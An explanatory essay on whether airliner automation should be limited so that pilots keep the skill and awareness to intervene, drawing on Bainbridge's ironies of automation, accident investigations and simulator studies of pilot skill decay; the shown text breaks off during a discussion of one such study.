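# Limiting aircraft automation so that pilots can still intervene

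## What cockpit automation does and what it leaves to the pilot

Flight deck automation is the equipment that controls or guides an aircraft's path and speed, or processes information for its pilots. It does most of the flying on a modern airliner. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, cites an estimate by the FAA, which regulates American airlines, that crews use automation for 90 percent of flight time. Two pilots still sit at the controls, partly to deal with whatever the automation cannot. Relying on automation may make them less able to do this, because they may lose skill when they seldom fly by hand and lose track of what the systems are doing when they mostly watch. These concerns have led to proposals to limit automation.

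### The systems over one flight

Before departure, the pilots type the route into the flight management system or accept an upload. This computer stores the route and feeds it to the autopilot, but does not move the controls itself. The route is a string of points on the map, some with a required altitude or speed, and from these the computer works out a track, a vertical profile and a set of target speeds.

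At take-off a pilot flies by hand, usually with the autothrottle (the system that sets engine power) already on. The pilot's main guide is the flight director, described in the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots of light aircraft. The flight director uses airspeed, altitude, heading and navigation signals to compute the pitch and roll needed to meet the targets that the pilots have set. It displays the required pitch and roll as bars on the attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's tilt against the horizon. The pilot steers until the aircraft symbol sits on the bars.

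Once the aircraft has climbed to a minimum height, the pilot can engage the autopilot. US rules set that height at 500 feet unless the FAA has approved a lower one. The autopilot follows the same commands that drive the bars, but motors called servos move the control surfaces. If a controller assigns a heading of 270 degrees, the pilot turns a knob to 270. The system compares that with the present heading and bank, then selects a direction and an angle of bank (usually 30 degrees or less), and the servos roll the aircraft into the turn. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing for crews, advises pilots to centre the bars by hand before they engage the autopilot, because otherwise the autopilot may overshoot the target or startle them with a large change of pitch or thrust.

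The autopilot and autothrottle divide the work, and the division changes during the flight. In the climb, the autothrottle holds a fixed thrust and the autopilot controls speed, lowering the nose to go faster and raising it to slow down. In level cruise, the autopilot uses pitch to hold altitude, so the autothrottle controls speed. On the approach, the autopilot follows the descent path and the autothrottle again controls speed. Each of these settings is a mode, and a small text display above the main flight instruments shows which modes are active. A pilot who misreads it can believe the automation is holding speed when it is not.

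During the cruise the autopilot normally follows the stored route. If a controller asks for a detour, the pilots can reprogram the flight management system, which means looking down and typing, or dial a heading into the panel in front of them, which turns the aircraft immediately. Airbus calls the first method managed guidance and the second selected guidance. Pilots have little opportunity to fly by hand at this stage, because airlines require the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where controllers may separate aircraft by 1,000 feet vertically instead of the older 2,000.

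The pilots set up the arrival in the flight computer before they start down. If the runway changes late, Airbus recommends that they dial in the new path rather than reprogram the computer close to the ground. The autopilot then picks up two radio beams from the runway, one marking its centreline and the other a descent path of typically 3 degrees. Some aircraft can then land themselves, but more often a pilot disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. According to the FAA's guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), take-off and landing are usually the only manual flying of a flight.

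On aircraft that have it, envelope protection works in the background throughout the flight. These aircraft are fly-by-wire, meaning that computers and electrical signals replace the mechanical linkage between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. The protection is software in those computers that resists or prevents commands that would take the aircraft beyond safe limits. Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023) explains that the software on Airbus aircraft limits speed, pitch, bank, structural load and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. The system can also add thrust when the aircraft is getting too slow. The protections survive any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures remove some or all of them, so a crew can lose them while already dealing with several faults.

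The aircraft manufacturer Airbus reports an 89 percent fall in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of aircraft with this protection. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in displays, engines and crew training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the fall is due to the software. Even a fraction of it would be a large benefit, though, and anyone who wants less automation has to take that into account.

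Pilots cannot normally switch off envelope protection, unlike everything else on the list. They can switch off an autopilot whenever they like, but they cannot normally deselect the primary flight controls, even where those are largely automatic, a distinction the FAA drew in *Advisory Circular 120-67* (1997). The rule interpreted in the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016) requires quick-disconnect controls for the autopilot and autothrottle within easy reach of each pilot, on the control wheel and on the thrust levers.

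### Levels of automation and the two pilots

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General sorts the possible combinations into four levels.

| Level | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilots do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-flight | On | On | Program the flight in advance and supervise |
| Tactical auto-flight | On | On | Direct changes of heading, speed and altitude from a control panel |
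| Manual | Off | On | Fly by hand with flight director guidance, mainly at take-off, initial departure and landing |
| All automation off | Off | Off | Fly by hand without the flight director, for instance to avoid a collision or recover from a stall |

Some smaller regional jets have no autothrottle, and the FAA lists other combinations of automation that it wants pilots to practise, such as autopilot on with autothrottle off. "Manual flight" can therefore involve different amounts of automation. A pilot who follows the flight director's bars while the autothrottle manages speed is flying manually, but gets no practice at judging power and little at working out where the aircraft should point.

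At every level of automation, the crew has the same two roles. The pilot flying is responsible for the flight path and, in the FAA's terms, is always controlling the aircraft, whether the automation is on or off. The pilot monitoring checks that path, watches the modes and systems, cross-checks the other pilot's actions and handles secondary tasks such as messages to the company. The FAA also expects both pilots to know the current and intended flight path at all times and to be fully capable of flying it by hand, which is demanding when the automation is flying for nine-tenths of the flight.

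### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

The designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and so automate whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them, and so may end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support in doing them. In practice, the two main tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

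Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot the target and oscillate around it. Fine control fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. That expert will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Operators who no longer trust their own manual skill also cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the system or from their own clumsy input.

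Intervening also requires knowledge, which people recall more easily the more often they use it, and a feel for the current state of the system. Bainbridge observes that manual operators acquired that feel by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Someone who has to act at once has no time to do this.

Monitoring is also harder than it sounds. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than a person, yet it asks a person to check that the computer is doing the job properly. The operator cannot repeat the calculations in real time and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

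Many plants can shut down automatically when something fails, but an aircraft in the air cannot. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" uses it as an example of a process that someone or something must stabilise instead. The paper suggests that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise in a simulator. Simulators can't be programmed with faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies. The paper's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they give operators the least experience of intervening.

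Automation can still be the better choice. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, whatever the investment. The paper also cites experiments with mixed results. In one, people controlled a single simple task better by hand, but overall they controlled a busy cockpit simulator better with an autopilot. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think.

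The paper provides little evidence about airliners. It reasons from studies of plant operators and of memory, and is best read as a prediction. It argues that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills to draw on.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review by Barry Strauch that reuses Bainbridge's title, compared the prediction with the accidents that followed. Strauch had worked at the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States. In three of the accidents, the autothrottle did not hold the speed the crew had selected. In 1984 a DC-10 landed in New York about 30 knots above its selected 155 after an autothrottle malfunction, and ran off the runway. In 2009 a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam slowed from a selected 144 knots to 107, also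 after an autothrottle malfunction, and crashed, killing nine people. In 2013 a Boeing 777 struck the edge of the runway area at San Francisco about 20 knots below its selected 132, and three people died. Its autothrottle was working but had gone into a mode that did not control speed, and the crew did not realise it.

These cases mostly support the claim about awareness. In each one, the pilots left speed to the autothrottle and stopped checking it. Whether their manual flying skills had also declined is a separate question, although Strauch notes that the airline in the San Francisco accident told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flight. That accident also suggests remedies other than more manual flying. The crew had only a small visual cue to the mode change, with no sound, and Boeing had not told airlines that the autothrottle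 could stop controlling speed in this way. A better warning alone might have prevented the accident.

Strauch also describes a 1994 crash near Columbus, Ohio. The captain had failed two qualifying flight tests before passing each on the second attempt, and usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. In cloud and light snow, the autopilot held the path well, but the captain had to control speed by hand and let it fall below the stalling speed. The automation seems to have hidden a weakness that was there from the start, rather than causing the captain's skill to fade. More hand flying would at least have exposed that weakness.

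Flying became much safer even though the ironies Bainbridge described were real. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major US airline accidents a year were not uncommon. By 2017, fatal ones had become rare. Strauch credits better hardware, procedures, oversight and training, along with systems that warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft.

### The case for a limit

Put as an argument, the case for limiting automation runs like this:

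1. Some situations in flight, often called edge cases, defeat the automation and need a pilot.
2. The more the automation flies, the less pilots practise, and their flying skills decay.
3. The more the automation flies, the less aware pilots are of what the aircraft is doing.
4. At a takeover, the moment when a pilot assumes manual control, lost skill and lost awareness both make an accident more likely.
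5. Therefore some limit on automation would make flying safer.

The four premises are all empirical and matters of degree, so logic can't settle them. Edge cases may be common or very rare. Skills may fade in weeks or last for years, and some may fade faster than others. Pilots with spare time might pay closer attention to the flight or let their minds wander.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not follow without the further premise that the limit removes more accident risk than it adds. Let *r* be the share of flights in which a pilot has to take over, *d* the amount by which the limit reduces the chance that such a takeover ends in an accident, and *c* the accident risk that the limit adds to an average flight. The limit makes flying safer only if *r* × *d* is greater than *c*.

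To illustrate how demanding that is with invented numbers, suppose one flight in 10,000 requires the pilot to take over, and regular practice cuts the chance of an accident on those flights from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Practice then prevents one accident in every two million flights. If the extra hand flying causes accidents more often than that, passengers are worse off.

Both sides of the inequality are hard to measure. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written by a group of regulators, industry representatives and researchers, drew on accident, incident and routine flight data from around the world. It concluded that automated systems had contributed significantly to safety, which makes *c* a serious concern. It also concluded that pilots frequently head off risks and that the aviation system relies on their doing so, which suggests that *r* is not negligible.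 But it found very little data on the occasions when pilots rescue a situation. Accident files also tend to omit the mistakes that autopilots prevent, since those flights usually land safely.

A limit on automation also has to be better than the alternatives. If simulator sessions keep pilots just as sharp, an airline can give them practice without adding any risk to passengers.

### Four things to limit

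"Limiting automation" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on another.

An airline can limit how often its crews use the automation. This is the most direct way to address lost practice, and the closest to Bainbridge's hands-on period in each shift. Airbus tells crews in its briefing that the autopilot and autothrottle should be engaged throughout airline flights, especially in marginal weather or at unfamiliar airports, because this frees attention. But in its manual flying policy, Airbus also considers it paramount that pilots regularly fly by hand on those flights. To follow both recommendations, someone has to decide which flights are easy enough to practise on.

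A designer can limit the automation's authority, meaning its power to refuse or override the pilot's commands. The argument for doing so rests on rare situations in which the pilot is right and the software is wrong. It has little to do with keeping pilots in practice, since a crew could hand-fly every approach in an aircraft whose software can still override their commands on bank angle.

Regulators can limit how many pilots automation replaces. Under one current proposal, extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would be alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests. Under the other, single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly a large airliner for the whole flight. Rejecting both would keep a second pilot to cross-check the first, but it would not improve either pilot's skills.

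Finally, designers can automate a warning and leave the response to the pilot, or automate both. The terrain displays that Strauch credits with reducing crashes into high ground automate only the warning. They show the crew a predicted conflict with the terrain early enough for the pilot to turn away.

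## Situations that automation cannot resolve

The argument for limiting automation rests on edge cases that arise from bad sensor data, combinations of failures that no checklist covers, damage worse than the designers assumed, or decisions that depend on facts the system does not have. The cause largely determines whether the automation disconnects, acts wrongly or cannot help, and therefore what is left for the pilot to do.

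### Bad sensor data

An autopilot that is working perfectly will still compute the wrong command if one of its input measurements is wrong. Airliners therefore carry several sensors of each important kind, and computers compare the readings. If one reading out of three is odd, the computers can easily reject it. But if ice blocks several probes at once, the computers may detect only that the readings disagree, or the readings may match but be wrong.

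When the computers detect a problem they cannot resolve, the autopilot usually disconnects, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009 after ice blocked the airspeed probes. If they don't detect the problem, the automation keeps acting on false data. Software pushed the nose down for this reason on Qantas 72 in 2008 and in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Extra sensors do not help if the software that chooses between them is faulty. The 2013 report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cites a Boeing 777 that pitched out of control near Perth in 2005. The system had already identified one of its accelerometers as faulty, but a software anomaly let that accelerometer's readings reach the flight computer and the autopilot. The aircraft's manuals gave the crew no specific actions for the situation that resulted.

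Pilots can often handle bad airspeed data by setting a pitch and thrust that give a safe speed. The working group considered training in this method very effective, but warned that one failed sensor can set off a cascade of misleading indications, to which pilots may respond wrongly. Because the method is a rule, a computer could follow it too, so bad airspeed data looks like the easiest edge case to handle in software.

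### Failures without a checklist

Pilots have written instructions for most failures on an airliner. Someone has to anticipate a failure to write instructions for it, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. A system with 100 parts that can fail has 100 possible single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and an airliner has thousands of parts. Most combinations are harmless or extremely unlikely, but nobody can examine them all.

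Some people the working group interviewed worried that failures without a checklist were becoming more common. Newer avionics share data and computing, whereas older ones were separate boxes, so a fault in one system can now show up in several others, and manufacturers find it harder to test every combination. The group had no figures for the trend, but it recommended general strategies for crews who face a malfunction with no procedure.

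In January 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power at low altitude on the approach to Heathrow. British investigators called the situation unprecedented. The crew had no checklist for it and no time to use one, but they kept the aircraft under control, with its wings level, until it hit the ground.

### Qantas 32: damage beyond the design assumptions

On 4 November 2010 an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard left Singapore for Sydney as Qantas flight 32. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) traced the burst to an oil pipe whose wall was too thin. The pipe cracked, the leaking oil caught fire, and the fire separated the disc from its shaft. The disc then sped up until it broke into three main pieces, which tore through the engine casing.

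Designers plan for engine discs that burst. Under the guidance that Airbus used to certify the A380, they trace the paths that fragments could take, mostly one large fragment at a time, and calculate the chance that each would be catastrophic. They also route backup wiring away from the wiring it backs up. On Qantas 32, one fragment cut the wiring in the front of the left wing and another cut a bundle in the belly that held backup wires for some of the same systems. Debris damaged about 650 wires in all. The ATSB concluded that the damage exceeded what the certification model predicted.

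The aircraft lost one of its two hydraulic systems, the generators on two engines, part of its braking and the slats on the front of the wing, which help the aircraft fly slowly. The captain had set the autopilot to level off and expected the autothrottle to hold 250 knots, but the autothrottle was no longer active, so the captain pulled the thrust levers back by hand. The autopilot still worked and flew the aircraft for most of the next hour and three-quarters.

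The crew had to decide whether to land at once, climb or wait. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they circled near the airport and worked through the procedures on the fault display, which took about 50 minutes. The display indicated that the envelope protections had been lost, but the only one lost was the automatic thrust at low speed. Cabin crew who had seen the damage tried to call the cockpit on the emergency line, but the pilots mistook its horn for another fault warning and cancelled it.

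Eventually one pilot went into the cabin and saw fuel streaming from the left wing in a trail about half a metre wide. The crew had begun a fuel transfer as part of the engine-failure procedure. As more fuel messages appeared, they decided to transfer no more because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact. A program that ran each procedure in turn might have kept pumping fuel through a damaged system, though it is hard to say how much harm that would have done.

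The software for calculating the landing distance also initially failed to give the pilots a result. It multiplied the distance by a safety margin, once for each failed system if the aircraft was at or below its maximum landing weight, but only once in total if it was heavier. The pilots first entered the maximum landing weight and nine failed systems, so the software applied the margin nine times. (A hypothetical margin of 10 percent would multiply the distance by about 2.4.) The resulting distance was longer than the runway, and the software displayed "no result". The pilots then entered the true weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, and the software calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare.

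Before the approach, the captain disconnected the autopilot to check how the aircraft handled, then re-engaged it. The autopilot disconnected by itself twice during the descent because of the high angle of attack. After the second disconnection, at about 800 feet, the captain flew by hand. Two genuine low-energy warnings sounded, and the captain added thrust each time. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody aboard was hurt. The crew could not shut down one engine, and firefighters had to flood it with foam three hours later to stop it.

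Qantas 32 is good evidence that automation cannot resolve every situation. It is weaker evidence for more hand flying, since the crew hand-flew little apart from the control checks and the last 800 feet, and mostly contributed judgement about which procedures and results to trust. There were also five pilots in the cockpit, an unusually large number, because of a training exercise. The ATSB thought that the normal crew would probably have responded in much the same way, but perhaps taken longer.

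### US Airways 1549: facts the system did not have

The captain of US Airways flight 1549 had much less time. On 15 January 2009 the Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds about 2,800 feet above the ground, shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport with 155 people aboard, and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The cockpit recording ended about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

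Within about ten seconds the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a backup source of electricity, and then took control from the first officer. The first officer turned to the checklist for failure of both engines. Restarting them required 300 knots, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 after the strike. Later steps required switching the engines off, waiting 30 seconds and switching them on again. The crew followed as much of the checklist as they could, but it suited an aircraft with more speed and more time.

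Meanwhile, a controller offered three runways at LaGuardia in turn. The captain refused the first two, doubted that the aircraft could reach any runway, and asked about Teterboro in New Jersey. The controller cleared the aircraft to land there, and the captain replied, "we can't do it." The aircraft landed on the Hudson River. Everyone aboard survived, but five people were seriously injured.

The flight management system could not help with this choice because it had no information about which stretch of river was clear, and no way to weigh the certainty of ditching against the risk of falling short of a runway in a crowded city. The ground-proximity system, working as designed, issued 15 alerts in the last minute and a half. Some warned about terrain and the landing gear, which did not help a crew that intended to land on water with the wheels up.

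The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival. In its statement of probable cause, reproduced by the accident archive BAAA, it listed the crew's decisions among the reasons people survived. The investigators also agreed with the public's intuition that "fortuitous" circumstances had helped (Rosenkrans, 2010, *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)*).

Automation also helped. The captain was overloaded on the final approach and had trouble holding the intended speed. France's investigation agency, the BEA, wrote in comments attached to the NTSB's report that the protection against a high angle of attack had played a positive role. The flight therefore supports having both pilots who can glide an airliner by hand and software that limits their control inputs.

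Part of the captain's decision was arithmetic. A computer could work out faster than a person whether a glide will reach a runway, using height, speed, wind and the aircraft's glide performance. Judging the river as a landing site is harder to automate.

### The JetBlue pitch-down of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. The preliminary notice in the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* describes a pitch-down that lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The drop probably happened while control was switching between two of the computers that move the elevators, which pitch the aircraft, and the ailerons, which roll it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants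 had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

Four weeks later Airbus warned airlines that one version of the software, a recent release, left these computers vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reproduces the warning. Dewi Daniels, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, calls the mechanism a "single event upset", in which one high-energy particle flips a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor.

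European and American regulators issued emergency orders on the day of the warning, 28 November. The European order required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight with passengers. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, a solar-physics centre in Belgium, reports that around 6,000 aircraft were affected. The remedy was to revert to an earlier version of the software.

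The particle explanation is likely but not yet settled. The NTSB calls the software design a "possible contributing factor" and describes the investigation as ongoing, according to its account as reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The board issued its preliminary report on 29 January 2026.

This case does little to support the argument for more hand flying. The autopilot recovered the aircraft within seconds, and the crew's main decision was to divert. In the worst case that Airbus described, the structure could have failed before a pilot had time to react, so practice would not have helped. Engineers removed the danger. The incident does show that an update to a mature aircraft can introduce a new fault.

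### What pilots deal with on ordinary flights

Famous rescues are weak evidence of how often airliners need their pilots. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group looked for broader evidence in 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 reports from pilots and controllers, and 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers watched the crew. Major incidents here are officially investigated events that did not count as accidents.

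The observed flights show why the group's first finding was that the aviation system relies on pilots to reduce risk. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned and programmed it, and bad weather was a threat on almost 60 percent of flights. Much of the work is mundane, such as checking holding patterns against a chart because some of those stored in flight computers are wrong. One airline described a simple instruction, to reach a given altitude by a given point, that looked correct at a quick glance when its crews typed it into one type of flight computer but produced the wrong guidance.

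Its third finding was that pilots successfully manage equipment malfunctions in normal operations, though less well when they lack knowledge of the system or when no checklist quite applies. The observers recorded malfunctions on 20 percent of ordinary flights. Malfunctions also occurred in more than half of the major incidents but only 15 percent of the accidents. The group's explanation is that pilots in the major incidents had contained the problem before it became an accident.

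That may be right, but the figures support it only weakly. Fifteen percent of 26 accidents is about four. A serious malfunction can also prompt an investigation even if the flight ends safely, so files of major incidents would contain many malfunctions regardless of how skilled the pilots were.

The 20 percent figure is far higher than the share of flights on which a pilot must take over, *r* in the inequality from the previous section. The group's definition of a threat included anything that could make a flight more complex and potentially reduce its safety margin. Most malfunctions are minor or have a checklist, and the autopilot can often keep flying while the crew deals with them. The group's data are not enough to determine how far below 20 percent *r* is.

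The group's three chairs came from the FAA, the pilots' union and the airlines' trade association, which all had a stake in the subject but different interests.

The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker offer a more general reason to expect that people will always be needed. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024), they distinguish work as designers and managers imagine it from work as people actually do it. The two never match exactly, because nobody can foresee all the conditions of real work. People close the gap by adapting, so the variability that engineers usually treat as a source of error also keeps the system running. In one study Hollnagel and Dekker cite, operating-room staff had to reconfigure a new patient monitor before every procedure to make it usable, and did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen.

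The argument that human variability is an asset fits the crew of Qantas 32, who departed from the expected sequence when they stopped transferring fuel. But the argument is about work in general and includes no data on how often variability helps or harms. Variability also includes errors, such as misreading a mode or pulling back on the controls instead of pushing forward. Showing that it is an asset on balance would require comparing the accidents it prevents with the ones it causes.

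### Why rescues are hard to count

That comparison is difficult because failed interventions are better documented than successful ones. Investigators may spend years on a failure, but a success may leave them nothing to investigate. The working group's twenty-fifth finding was that data on successful interventions is scarce. The observed flights were the only source it could identify that deliberately recorded good performance. Even investigators of major incidents, where pilots had often prevented an accident, tended to write about what went wrong.

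Accident files include only the edge cases that pilots fail to resolve, so they can't be used alone to estimate how many accidents pilots prevent. If *n* edge cases occur and pilots resolve a share *s* of them, the files will contain *n* × (1 − *s*). Four accidents could be what remains of eight edge cases if pilots resolve half of them, or of 4,000 if they resolve 99.9 percent. Pilots prevent nearly a thousand times as many accidents in the second case as in the first.

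Investigators also cannot rely on minor incidents alone to anticipate accidents. The group found no simple relation between how often a type of event appears in incident reports and how often it occurs in accidents, and some accidents had no earlier incidents that pointed to them.

An intervention is a rescue only if the flight would have gone worse without it, and better records of interventions would not settle that. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot in turbulence may have prevented an upset, or may have taken over from an autopilot that was controlling the aircraft adequately. Researchers could investigate this by rerunning a random sample of interventions from ordinary flights in a simulator with the automation left on. That would be expensive, and simulating a case like Qantas 32 would require an accurate model of the damage to the aircraft.

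### Whether automation is closing the gap

Engineers can often remove an edge case once it has occurred. After Qantas 32, Rolls-Royce added software that shuts the engine down before a loose turbine disc can spin fast enough to burst. If engineers keep making such fixes, fewer situations should need a pilot, and the case for limiting automation should weaken.

The working group noted that even collision avoidance, terrain warnings and envelope protection introduce new failure modes, and the JetBlue incident is a recent example. Designing against a past failure also may not protect an aircraft from a worse version of it. In 1989 a burst engine disc cut all the hydraulics that moved the flight controls of a DC-10, which crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 111 of the 296 people aboard. Regulators revised their guidance on burst discs in 1997, and Airbus designed the A380 to the European version,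 but the damage to Qantas 32, an A380, in 2010 still exceeded what the guidance modelled.

Engine bursts are one of the few types of edge case that have been counted over decades. The ATSB cites an industry study of large jet engines that found 58 disc bursts between 1969 and 2006 in which debris escaped the engine housing. Forty-six involved engines designed in the late 1960s, and 12 involved those designed in the 1980s. The burst on Qantas 32 was the first in the next generation of engines. The trend suggests that engineers learned from the earlier failures, but the older engines also had more years in which to fail. A fair comparison would use bursts per hour of operation, which these totals do not give.

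The same test would work for edge cases in general. Airlines and regulators would need to count the flights on which the automation disconnected, acted wrongly or could not respond, and on which a pilot's action changed the outcome. They would then divide by the total number of flights and compare successive generations of aircraft. They should also separate repeats of known causes from new causes. Good engineering should eliminate the repeats. But if new causes keep appearing at the old rate, edge cases are not running out, and pilots will still have to deal with them. A falling rate of new causes, on aircraft that also receive frequent software updates, would be the best evidence that fewer situations remain that automation cannot resolve.

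## How flying skills decay without practice

The case for limiting automation depends on the idea that pilots who seldom fly by hand become worse at it, which psychologists call skill decay. Measuring skill decay properly requires testing the same person before and after a period without practice. The main studies of airline pilots tested each pilot only once, so they mostly compare pilots who practise a lot with those who practise little.

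Manual flight takes two kinds of skill. One is hand control, which means holding a path and a speed by reading the instruments and moving the controls. The other is mental: knowing where the aircraft is without a moving map, remembering which step comes next, planning a descent, or working out which instrument has failed. A pilot planning a descent might allow 3 nautical miles for every 1,000 feet, so that losing 30,000 feet takes about 90 miles, and then adjust for wind. The flight management system normally does this calculation and the autopilot does the steering, so automation takes away practice at both kinds of skill.

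### Why thinking fades faster than hand control

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. They measured skill loss as the drop in average performance divided by the spread between individuals. There was almost no loss immediately after training (0.01), but after more than a year it was 1.4, enough to put the average person at about the 8th percentile of people fresh from training. People lost less on physical tasks than on mental ones, and less on tasks that depend on speed than on those that depend on accuracy.

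*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment that trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without any flying. Pilots who had learned hand control well kept most of it, but their mental arithmetic, sense of position and memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), Stephen Casner, the NASA psychologist who led the 2014 study, compares hand-eye skills to tying shoes or riding a bike. People learn them by repetition until they no longer have to think about them, whereas a thinking skill requires the pilot to stop, recall earlier experience and apply it. Feedback probably matters too. A pilot who drifts off the path sees a needle move and can correct at once, but gets no such signal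 after forgetting a step. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another statistical review, also found greater decay on tasks with heavier mental demands and on tasks made up of separate steps rather than continuous control.

These reviews cover many kinds of work, so they are a better guide to which skills fade first than to how many months a pilot has before they fade. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer review of 457 reports, notes that the earlier reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps in practice. Airline pilots also stop practising only some skills. Most still fly the take-off and landing by hand, but may go years without navigating by anything except the flight computer.

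### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner's team put 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, into a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew some segments on autopilot, some by hand using the flight director's bars, and some by hand using only the basic instruments, which is called flying on raw data. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale.

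The pilots mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand. On raw-data approaches, one pilot strayed too far from the centreline beam and two from the descent beam, and the pilots quickly noticed and abandoned the landing. They had more trouble with speed. In the climb after an abandoned landing, known as a missed approach, pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds on raw data and only 2 of 32 with the flight director. (These figures come from the results table. The paper's text swaps the two conditions, apparently by mistake.) Casner and colleagues call these skills largely intact, but missing more than a third of the speeds in the busiest part of the flight is a substantial exception.

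For the thinking tasks, the researchers took away the flight management system and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. Fifteen of the 16 pilots made at least one error. All but one tuned the beacon correctly and all but one reached it, so they still knew how to use the equipment, but they lost track of the flight. Four read a lower altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must climb away, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.

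The researchers also made three instruments fail, after disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Failure | Pilots who noticed | Pilots who cross-checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

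Nearly all the pilots diagnosed the airspeed failure, but nearly all also set off the stall warning, on average between four and five times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Recognising the fault was evidently not enough for them to set a safe pitch and thrust in time. A real crew might have done better, because the researchers had told the second pilot to carry out routine tasks but not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

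The experiment is weaker evidence about rates of decay than it first appears. Eleven of the pilots said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but none practised navigating by radio beacons. Their navigation may have been worse because they had practised it less, even if hand-flying and beacon navigation fade equally fast. The experiment also had no earlier scores for comparison, although all 16 pilots said they had trained considerably in both skills early in their careers.

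Pilots whose thoughts more often strayed from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that closely monitoring the automation may itself keep pilots' thinking skills in practice. But some pilots may be less attentive than others and make more errors for that reason.

John Hansman, who directs a centre for air transportation at MIT, told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable sample given the expense of realistic simulators. The sample is still too small to give precise percentages. Three of the 16 pilots went below the minimum altitude, which is compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 46 percent.

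### Scores against the required standard

In *Diminishing Skills?*, airline captain Michael Gillen (2010) compared pilots' raw-data flying with the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate and with the pilots' own opinion of their flying. Thirty pilots from US airlines flew five manoeuvres in a simulator without a briefing: a take-off, an engine failure during take-off, a holding pattern, an instrument approach and a missed approach. They had no flight director, autothrottle or map. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 met the certificate standard and 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected.

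The average grade was below the standard on every manoeuvre. It ranged from under 2.4 for the holding pattern, which pilots rarely if ever fly on raw data, to 3.2 for the take-off.

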